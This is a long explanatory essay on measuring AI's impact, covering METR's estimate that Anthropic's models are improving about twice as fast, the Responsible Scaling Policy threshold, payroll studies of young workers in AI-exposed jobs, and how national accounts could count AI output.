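Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

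The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, for instance, a ratio of 1.9 would mean it now rises by 19.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
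|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two interpretations of the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is probably the better guide.

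The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's latest internal models. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A comparison with the past doesn't show what caused the change, as the consulting firm found when its staff wrote more reports in June. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It thinks that factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025, and guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At 80%, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

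Readers can't check the reasoning behind METR's assessment, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removals and describe the missing evidence in general terms, such as measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

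The public part of the case rests on benchmarks, which suit tasks with a clear right answer. METR's update two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested some other abilities. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index built from well-specified tasks could therefore start rising twice as fast while models' ability to decide what to research improves more slowly.

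### Thresholds as advance hypotheses

A firm that promises in January to renew its AI licences only if staff finish 10% more reports has to count reports from then on and choose a baseline to compare them with. The threshold works as a hypothesis written down before the data come in, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

Anthropic has such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that link its safety precautions to what its models can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the July 2026 version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to computing power or other inputs.

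| Part of the threshold | What Anthropic has to measure | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | One index of capability, over several years | An index of well-specified tasks |
| The fastest sustained rate before AI | A dated baseline | The rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Plausibly due to AI | Growth in computing power, staff and other inputs | Growth in training computing power ruled out, and a tentative 80% for AI |

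The policy's baseline differs slightly from the one METR used, and the difference could matter. If progress averaged 10 points a year in the earlier period but ran at 12 during its best sustained stretch, a current rate of 19 is 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the best. The comparison could also understate the speedup, because AI was already helping with research by 2025 and a baseline from before then might be slower.

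The policy refers to the pace of progress, and doubling that pace takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, his uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic could say in April that AI had not come close to doubling its progress while Kwa estimated an uplift above 2. Cotra, who also works at METR but had no part in the assessment, uses a different model to estimate the uplift needed to double the pace. She gets four to nine times, or perhaps ten now that the easier discoveries are gone. A company that asked its researchers how much faster they worked and compared the answer with 2 would be measuring uplift rather than the pace of progress.

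Anthropic has used a staff survey as evidence that it had not met its threshold. METR reviewed that argument in May 2026 and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In March, however, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported four times the output. Redwood Research doubted, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that this meant four times the speed at everything.

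Even a good measure can give an estimate awkwardly close to a threshold. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also become less confident in its judgement because its task-based tests were no longer registering improvements.

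METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in the document it filed before selling shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already met it.

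Much of this dispute arises because the policy sets a single number, while the best available estimate is an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waits for its central estimate to reach 2 would not yet have acted at 1.9, but one that acts as soon as it can't rule out 2 would have. Anthropic could settle this in advance by stating how likely a doubling must be for the threshold to be met, which index and baseline dates it will use, and whether unreleased models count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. The figures on AI's share of the research and on computing power would help identify the cause of any speedup, but determining whether progress had doubled would still require an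 index and a baseline.

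## Testing whether AI changed employment

An employer whose staff get more done with AI may need fewer of them, or may win more work and need more. Suppose 100 translators each finish 10 documents a week, and AI doubles their speed. If clients still want 1,000 documents a week, 50 translators can do the work. If cheaper translation leads clients to order 2,500, the agency needs 125. So an economist couldn't work out what happened to jobs from uplift alone, even with a perfect estimate of it.

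Most economists who study this question rank occupations by exposure to AI, then compare employment in the most exposed occupations with employment in the least exposed.

### Two ways to score exposure

In 2023, when little data existed on how people used chatbots, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues scored occupations on their theoretical exposure to language models. They had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in the O*NET database without lowering the quality. In one version of the score, called β, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, ½ if it would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

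Anthropic's observed exposure measure, published in March 2026, uses chats that its usage pipeline has matched to O*NET tasks. According to TechInformed, a task counts for more when people do it for work, and when they hand it to Claude rather than ask for help with it.

The table shows what the two scores might be for an imaginary claims clerk who spends a fifth of the week on each task. In the observed column, automated work counts as 1 and assisted work as ½.

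| Task | Theoretical | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Enter claims in a database | 1 | 1 (employers have automated it) |
| Write to customers | 1 | ½ (clerks draft with AI's help) |
| Check claims against the policy | ½ | 0 |
| Interview witnesses | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect the damage | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | **50%** | **30%** |

By Anthropic's figures, language models could in theory cover 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%.

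Jobs rated as vulnerable don't necessarily disappear. Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to score American jobs by how easily employers could move them abroad. It rated about a quarter of jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those still had healthy growth.

### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The August 2026 version follows one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by the 2023 β score and counts the workers in each group by age.

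Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, every 100 of them would have become 110. They became 89, which is 19% fewer. The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gave 15%. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm.)

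Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, so the study found no general loss of jobs. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also got nearly the same result when they ranked occupations by Claude use. With five further exposure measures, employment among the most exposed young workers fell 10% to 13%. The occupations to watch are therefore fairly similar under the 2023 ratings and the later logs, although the two sources give different estimates of how much of each job AI does.

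Young people's employment fell most in occupations where the logs show that users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and not in those where users mostly work alongside it. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved. But the logs date from 2025 and later, and the fall began in 2023, so employers who stopped hiring juniors for some other reason might have turned to AI to get the work done.

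### What the comparison assumes

The payroll study uses a difference-in-differences comparison, as Snow did for south London districts with different water suppliers. An example with invented numbers shows what this method relies on.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 (invented) | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Less exposed jobs | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |

The difference between the two changes is −100 − 100 = −200, so AI seems to have cost 200 exposed jobs. This is right only if exposed jobs would have grown as fast as the others had AI never arrived, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nothing in the table supports it. The same four numbers also fit other histories:

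| What would have happened without AI | Exposed jobs in 2026 | Less exposed jobs in 2026 | AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of job would have grown alike | 1,100 | 1,100 | −200 | −200 |
| Exposed jobs were already in decline | 900 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither would have grown, but 100 people who couldn't get exposed jobs took the others | 1,000 | 1,000 | −100 | 0 |

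Earlier data can help show whether exposed jobs were already in decline. For firms with records back to 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment among young workers in the groups most and least exposed to AI. By mid-2020, the most exposed group had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, as the pandemic favoured office work. It had lost that gain by November 2022, and by mid-2026 it had lost about 17 more points.

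They argue that if the fall were only the pandemic boom unwinding, it would have stopped once exposed jobs returned to their old level, but it went on for more than three years. That is a good argument against a temporary cause. But the exposed group lost roughly five points a year both before and after ChatGPT came out, with no obvious acceleration. A lasting change that began in about 2020 would also fit these figures.

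Older workers provide a second check. Anything that hurt exposed occupations in general, such as falling demand for what they produce, should have hurt older workers too. The remaining possible causes are those that mainly affect young workers.

### Rival causes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI narrowed only from 17.9 points to 17.8. They had already argued in a February reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software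 companies and banks.

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, in 2021 and 2022, and then cut back. Leaving computer occupations out of the payroll data barely changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

**Remote work.** Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for working from home. In the payroll data, the same adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, but the disagreement is unresolved.

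Adjusting for education shrinks the gap the most. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and accounting for that halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In the larger set of firms with records from 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. The lower figures are closer to the truth if the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. But if AI is good at exactly what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the higher figures are better. The data don't show which explanation is right. Occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees give some support to the AI explanation, because there too the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew.

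### Studies that find little effect

The Decoder describes a Danish study of 25,000 workers that found no measurable change in pay or hours, despite heavy use of AI. In the US, Goldschlag reports that more than 95% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected their headcount, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Researchers have also found no unusual shift in how workers are spread across occupations. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, and its evidence that hiring of young people had slowed was only just statistically significant, as Fortune (2026) noted in March. In July, when unemployment was 4.2%, the company's economist Peter McCrory wrote that he saw no significant effect from AI on the American labour market so far, according to Fortune (2026).

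Most of these findings are compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 are under a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. These young, exposed workers are therefore fewer than 6% of the sample, and a 21-point gap in their employment growth comes to about 1% of all jobs. Some of the people affected will have stayed in another job or gone back to study, so they don't count as unemployed. The main monthly survey of American households covers about 65,000 households, which Goldschlag considers too few to study groups such as programmers in their early twenties.

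The American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, is harder to reconcile with the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell 13 points behind employment in the least exposed jobs in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms (23 points and 21), but not on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers gained about 25 points on the others in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration may account for some of this. ADP's clients are also larger than the typical American firm. The direction of the 19% figure seems more reliable than its size, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying it to the whole economy.

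### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the US is short of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, and would be about 33.4 million had it kept to its 2005–2019 growth path. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the jobs are missing because employers never hired for them, not because of layoffs.

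The counterfactual here is a trend line drawn through earlier data, and the estimated shortfall is sensitive to its slope. If annual white-collar job growth after 2019 would have been 0.2 percentage points slower than the line implies, the counterfactual would be about 1.4% lower after seven years and the shortfall would drop to roughly 1 million jobs. With growth 0.6 or 0.7 points slower, there would be no shortfall.

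The timing casts doubt on AI as the main cause. White-collar employment was already falling in the spring of 2023, and Goldschlag estimates that only about 4% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services late that year. AI could more easily explain why the jobs haven't come back. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may be part of the explanation.

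The same report includes a better test, which compares industries that use AI widely with the wider economy. In those industries, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. If the average share had been 20%, for example, it would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The change is modest, and the average includes the unusual hiring of 2021 and 2022.

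### Anthropic's own workforce

Payroll records don't show why an employer decided not to hire someone. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons inside one company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, using its personnel files, AI logs, staff surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. Since early 2025, the junior share has fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. It hardly changed in non-technical departments, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary.

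These are shares, and Anthropic tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 over the period, a fall from 21% to 14% would mean the number of juniors doubled, from 210 to 420.

In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Output per person also rose as staff adopted AI agents. The study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, following each person over time, and the adopters began adding much more code. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and they may have done so just as they started projects that needed a lot of code.

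The managers' answers are the most useful part, because the managers named AI as the reason. Their answers suggest checking whether the teams that use AI most at other firms cut junior hiring first. But they can't show that AI caused the whole fall even at Anthropic, let alone in other firms. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and a rich and famous employer can fill its posts with experienced people whether or not AI can do a junior's work.

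Anthropic also sells the product in question and did not release the underlying data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* doubted the motives behind the study and its framing. The newspaper said the company could list on the stock market as soon as November.

### Writing the hypothesis down first

A researcher who starts from "AI is hurting young workers" can choose among half a dozen exposure scores, as many age groups, several start dates and any number of adjustments. Candidate-gene researchers had similar freedom, and most of the links they published were probably false, so it is better to commit to the details before the data arrive. For data from January 2027 onwards, a hypothesis might read:

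- **Which workers:** people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations by the 2023 score, compared with people of the same age in the least exposed fifth.
- **When:** the gap widens between January 2027 and December 2028, and it widens first at the firms that adopted AI agents first.
- **How much:** by at least three percentage points a year, against about five a year so far. Less than one point a year counts as no effect.
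- **What would count against it:** the gap closes when interest rates fall, or widens just as fast at firms that don't use AI, or experienced workers in the same occupations lose ground equally quickly.

That last condition is a good reason to write the hypothesis down in advance, because researchers might be tempted to revise it after seeing the results. If experienced workers did start to lose ground, the claim that AI had improved enough to replace them too might be true, but it would be a new hypothesis and would need new data.

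Brynjolfsson and colleagues came close to such a test without planning one. They published their finding in August 2025, and the gap then grew from 15% to 19% in data collected since. The finding is therefore unlikely to be a fluke. But the wider gap doesn't favour AI over remote work or disrupted schooling as the cause, since anyone who blamed those would also have expected it to grow.

### Data that would separate the explanations

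ADP removes the names of its client firms, so nobody can match its payrolls to records of which firms use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the highest Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. But high-use states may have more technology firms and more remote work, which could also have affected employment.

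The ideal, they say, would be frequently updated records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. To test causes, those records would also have to be linked to what each firm tells the Census Bureau about AI, including when it started using it. Each explanation would then predict something different:

| Explanation | What the linked records should show |
|---|---|
| AI | Firms cut junior hiring after adopting AI, compared with similar firms that haven't yet adopted it |
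| Higher interest rates | Firms that rely most on borrowing cut the most, whether or not they use AI |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Firms that grew fastest in 2021 and 2022 cut the most, and then stop |
| Remote work | Firms with the most remote staff cut the most, whether or not they use AI |
| Disrupted schooling | People who were students in 2020 and 2021 do worse for years, and those who studied later do better |

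Firms would still choose when to adopt AI, and a firm that already planned to hire fewer juniors might buy it for that reason. Regularly asking firms how many juniors they expect to hire, both before and after they adopt, would help detect this.

The US government collects some of the relevant data, but in separate surveys. Its monthly household survey records age and occupation but has no questions about AI. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks, but it withholds about 28% of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality because its samples are small. A newer annual survey was due to cover how much firms spent on AI in 2025. As of mid-2026, its latest results were for 2023, so the 2025 figures may not come out until 2028.

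## Measuring AI in the national accounts

Even with a perfect record of every job, measuring how much AI adds to a country's output would require adding millions of records into one total. That takes rules for what to include and how to avoid counting the same thing twice. Governments settled most of these rules in the 1930s and 1940s, when they built **national accounts**, the tables that show what a country produces, who earns income from it and what people buy. The best-known total in them is gross domestic product (GDP).

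### Kuznets's estimates for the Senate

In 1932 the American economy was collapsing, and no official figure measured the decline. Senator Robert La Follette believed that federal spending could end the Depression, but the government had too little information to decide where to spend, according to *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts today. At his urging, the Senate asked the Commerce Department for estimates. Simon Kuznets, an economist at the NBER, ran the project with a handful of staff.

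In the published results, Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, defined the nation's net product as the market value of all the goods and services produced in a year, minus the materials and equipment used up in producing them. He measured it alongside the income that people actually received:

| $ billion | 1929 | 1932 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income paid out (wages, dividends, rents and so on) | 81.1 | 48.9 | −40% |
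| Business savings (losses if negative) | 1.9 | −9.5 | |
| Income produced | 83.0 | 39.4 | −53% |

The two totals differ because firms went on paying people while making losses. Kuznets warned that the size of the losses depended on accounting habits, such as how firms valued unsold stock when prices were falling. Changing prices also made it harder to compare years. He thought no price index was good enough to correct for them properly, but a rough correction suggested that the purchasing power of income paid out had fallen by about 25%. The same records therefore gave a fall of 53%, 40% or 25%, depending on what the reader wanted to know.

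### Adding up without counting twice

Suppose a data centre sells computing to an AI developer, which sells an AI assistant to a firm of tax advisers, which sells advice to households. For simplicity, assume the data centre buys nothing from anyone.

| | Sales | Bought from the other firms | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | $30 | $0 | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| AI developer | $50 | $30 | $20 | $15 | $5 |
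| Tax advisers | $200 | $50 | $150 | $120 | $30 |
| **Total** | **$280** | **$80** | **$200** | **$145** | **$55** |

Adding up sales gives $280, which counts the computing three times, because its cost is also part of the price of the assistant and of the advice. If the AI developer bought the data centre, total sales would drop to $250 even though production hadn't fallen. Accountants therefore add up **value added**, which is each firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. That gives $200 whoever owns the data centre.

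We can also reach $200 by adding wages ($145) and profits ($55), or by adding up what households, the only final buyers, spent. The three totals must agree because every dollar that households pay ends up as somebody's wages or profit. If a firm fails to sell something, accountants treat the firm as having bought it for its own stocks. In practice, the three estimates come from different records and never match exactly, so comparing them is a good way to find errors.

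The assistant doesn't appear separately in the $200, because the advisers used it up in producing advice. If a household had bought the same assistant for $50, the full $50 would have counted.

Accountants also need a rule for what counts as production. Kuznets left out housework, partly for lack of data, and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which he put at about $2.7 billion for 1930. The first full American accounts, in 1947, included this rent but still left out housework and illegal income (Ruggles 1982, *The United States National Income Accounts, 1947-1977*). They also included an estimated value for the free services that banks gave depositors, a precedent that may matter for free chatbots.

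### Accounts for a war

A single total was of limited use to governments planning a war, which needed to know how much they could divert to weapons and whether people with higher wages and fewer goods to buy would push prices up. In Britain, James Meade and Richard Stone built accounts to answer such questions, and the government published them in 1941 at the urging of John Maynard Keynes, according to Deaton's encyclopedia entry on Stone.

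According to Kane's *Measures and Motivations* (2012), the White House planned to spend $56 billion on defence in 1943. Analysts subtracted this from an expected national income of $110 billion, which left $54 billion for everything else. The same calculation for 1941 had left $81 billion, so civilian spending seemed likely to fall by a third.

Milton Gilbert of the Commerce Department thought war spending should be subtracted from a larger total than Kuznets's national income. His new measure, gross national product (GNP), included business taxes and the wear on equipment, which Kuznets's measure left out. The government could spend the taxes on the war, and firms could put off replacing machines for a few years. For 1941, GNP came to $119.5 billion, against a national income of $94.7 billion. Gilbert also divided GNP by type of spending. He estimated that 42% of the war output would come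 from more work and higher productivity, 48% from cutting investment and durable goods, and about 10% from cutting everyday consumption and the government's other work.

In 1945 Stone drafted a set of accounts for a League of Nations meeting. Later international work built on his draft and led to the first United Nations System of National Accounts (SNA) in 1953. Most countries still follow the SNA, which is revised every decade or two.

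### Whether government spending counts

Kuznets disliked how the Commerce Department, building on his work, counted government spending. Suppose that firms sell households $100 of goods and pay $10 of that in tax, which the government spends on guards for their factories. The department's method gives a GNP of $110, with $100 from household spending and $10 from government spending. Kuznets would have counted only $100, because the guards are a cost of making the goods. If the firms had hired the same guards themselves, both methods would have given $100.

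He thought much government spending was like this, including spending on war. He also wanted to leave out what he called "regrettable necessities", such as the cost of commuting to work. He believed the purpose of an economy was to benefit individuals, and Kane quotes his remark that "production was for man, not man for production." He complained that the department's method guaranteed that government spending would raise measured growth whether or not anyone benefited.

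Gilbert and his colleagues replied in 1948 that nobody could apply Kuznets's test, because it required deciding which part of a road, a court or a police force serves businesses and which part serves individuals. Their own rule needed much less judgement, because anything a government or an individual buys counts as final. Kuznets admitted that his test was subjective, but argued that anyone who wants more than a count of transactions must first choose what the economy is for.

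Gilbert wanted to measure what the country could produce for a war, and Kuznets wanted to measure what people gained from production. Neither side had made an arithmetical mistake. The department's rule won, and GDP still counts government purchases as final output. That rule was the better choice for Gilbert's purpose, but Kuznets's objection is still a good reason not to read GDP as a measure of welfare.

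### Definitions first, causes later

Koopmans attacked the business cycle records of Kuznets's institute as measurement without theory, but Kuznets's own work doesn't fit neatly on either side of that argument.

Some of the history of national accounts supports starting with description. The 1934 estimates did not rely on any explanation of the Depression, and Ruggles says people used them mainly as a barometer. Clark Warburton, another American economist, published a breakdown of GNP into consumer and capital goods in 1934, before Keynes published the theory that made such breakdowns famous. Tily (2009), in *John Maynard Keynes and the Development of National Accounts in Britain, 1895–1941*, credits Alfred Flux, Arthur Bowley, Josiah Stamp and Colin Clark with pioneering work before the war.

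Good evidence also suggests that theory came first. Tribe (2005) argues in *Constructing National Income in Britain, 1907-41* that the 1941 accounts followed directly from Keynesian economics, although they also needed the data that statisticians had been gathering since the first Census of Production in 1907. In the US, the categories existed before the data to fill them. The Commerce Department lacked full spending figures in 1942, so it calculated GNP by adding taxes and depreciation to its income estimate. Until 1947 it estimated consumer spending on services and everyday goods as whatever was left over.

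Building the national accounts required definitions but not a theory of causes. Kuznets had to decide what counted as a product before he could add up production, but he didn't have to explain why it had collapsed. Theories about inflation and slumps later influenced how finely Gilbert, Meade and Stone divided the total.

### What the 2025 standard changes

In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission approved the first overhaul of the SNA since 2008 (Klyuev and Tebrake, *New Standards for Economic Data Aim to Sharpen View of Global Economy*). Two of the changes matter most for AI.

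Under the updated System of National Accounts, a country would publish its total investment in software and, beneath it, an "of which" line showing the part that is AI (Strassner, *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, slides for the International Monetary Fund). Statisticians value an AI system at its market price if a firm buys it, and at what it cost to build if the firm makes its own. A model that a firm builds for $8 million therefore enters the accounts at roughly $8 million, whether it later earns $80 million or nothing.

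The 2025 System of National Accounts also treats data as an asset if it is digital and brings an economic benefit. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million on staff who collect and clean claims records that it will use for years. Under the old rules, this was mostly a running cost. Under the new rules, the insurer has produced an asset worth about $2 million, and GDP is higher by that amount. Coyle and Poquiz point out a circularity in valuing data, because it becomes more valuable as the models trained on it improve, while its recorded cost stays the same.

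Neither change would alter the three-firm example much. The tax advisers rent their AI by subscription, so it would still be an intermediate input, and its cost would still be included in the price of their advice and not shown separately.

### What Coyle and Poquiz say still escapes

The most obvious gap is free use. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and some 400 million weekly users, so household spending figures included almost nothing for most of them. Statisticians could estimate the value of free use from the cost of providing the service or from the price of the paid version, much as they did with free banking, but the two methods could give very different estimates.

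Businesses' use of AI is also hard to measure. Official surveys often combine AI with other software, and some AI arrives in products that firms already had, such as Microsoft 365. Even a full record of purchases would miss changes in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought from each other would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. Statisticians would have had to count factories and their workers to measure that.

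AI can lower measured output while making people better off. If a household stops paying $200 for tax advice and gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $200 until the household spends the money on something else. The same can happen in public services, which statisticians often value by what they cost. A tax office that answers the same number of queries with half the staff would appear to produce less.

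Coyle and Poquiz suggest separate indicators for each gap, such as performance benchmarks for service quality and records of how long firms take to complete a process. Many of these indicators measure things that people would never pay for directly, so adding them to GDP would change what GDP means. Publishing them alongside GDP would be simpler.

### The "AI island"

Korinek and McKelvey tried to gather AI activity into one figure. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, ask readers to imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory stood on an island of its own. The island buys electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy and sells it the output of AI models. "AI GDP" is what the island produces minus what it imports. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but did this research in his other posts.)

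In the three-firm example, the data centre and the AI developer together sell $50 of AI to the tax advisers and pay their human staff $25. AI GDP is the remaining $25, before subtracting the cost of electricity.

For the real American economy, they worked in five steps.

1. They started from estimates of the electricity that AI data centres use and worked out how many hours each type of chip must have run.
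2. They multiplied those hours by the price of renting each chip, which gave $219 billion of computing in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023.
3. They assumed that half of the computing went into training models and research, and half into **inference**, which means running finished models for users.
4. They multiplied the inference half by 1.5, because AI companies charge more than their computing costs.
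5. They subtracted electricity and labour.

| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour in data centres and AI services | −11.3 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

This is about equal to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines, and roughly 145% more than in 2024. Chips and buildings cancel out because the island imports them and then counts them as its own investment.

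The assumption in step 3 that half the computing went to inference comes from anecdotal accounts, but the total doesn't depend on it much. If the share had been 70%, the same method would give $268 billion instead of $251 billion. The $251 billion is a rough estimate of a well-defined quantity, and a statistical agency could improve it with better data.

### From 145% to 2,658%

Korinek and McKelvey then correct for prices, as Kuznets wanted to. If people spend the same on bread and the price halves, they get twice as much bread. This correction is harder for AI because the product keeps changing, so they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on benchmark tests.

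By one measure, the price of a token (a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes) fell by about 97% a year, so the same money bought about 35 times as many tokens. Models' answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the same money bought only about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2). Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, so the real quantity of inference grew nearly 39-fold (2.4 × 16). For training, computing power roughly tripled and better methods let each unit do nearly three times as much, so the real quantity grew almost ninefold.

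After combining these and subtracting the inputs, they report that real AI GDP grew by 2,658% in 2025. In 2023 prices, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, more than the American economy produced in 2023.

Growth in spending accounts for very little of this. The figures imply that the overall price of AI fell by about 91% in 2025. Here is the growth that the same spending would give with other price changes:

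| Fall in the price of AI in a year | Growth in real AI GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 145% |
| 25% (already unusual in official statistics) | 226% |
| 50% | 389% |
| 91% (implied by their figures) | 2,658% |
| 95% | about 4,800% |

Moving from 91% to 95% nearly doubles the growth rate, so a choice about how to measure quality that would barely matter for bread can change the result by thousands of percentage points.

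Several choices are defensible. Suppose the consulting firm pays $100 a month per user in both years, and the number of extra reports each user finishes rises from two to three a month.

| What the firm is buying | Change in its price | Growth in the quantity of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A licence | None | 0% |
| Extra reports | From $50 to $33 each | 50% |
| Text of a fixed benchmark quality | Down 94% | About 1,500% |

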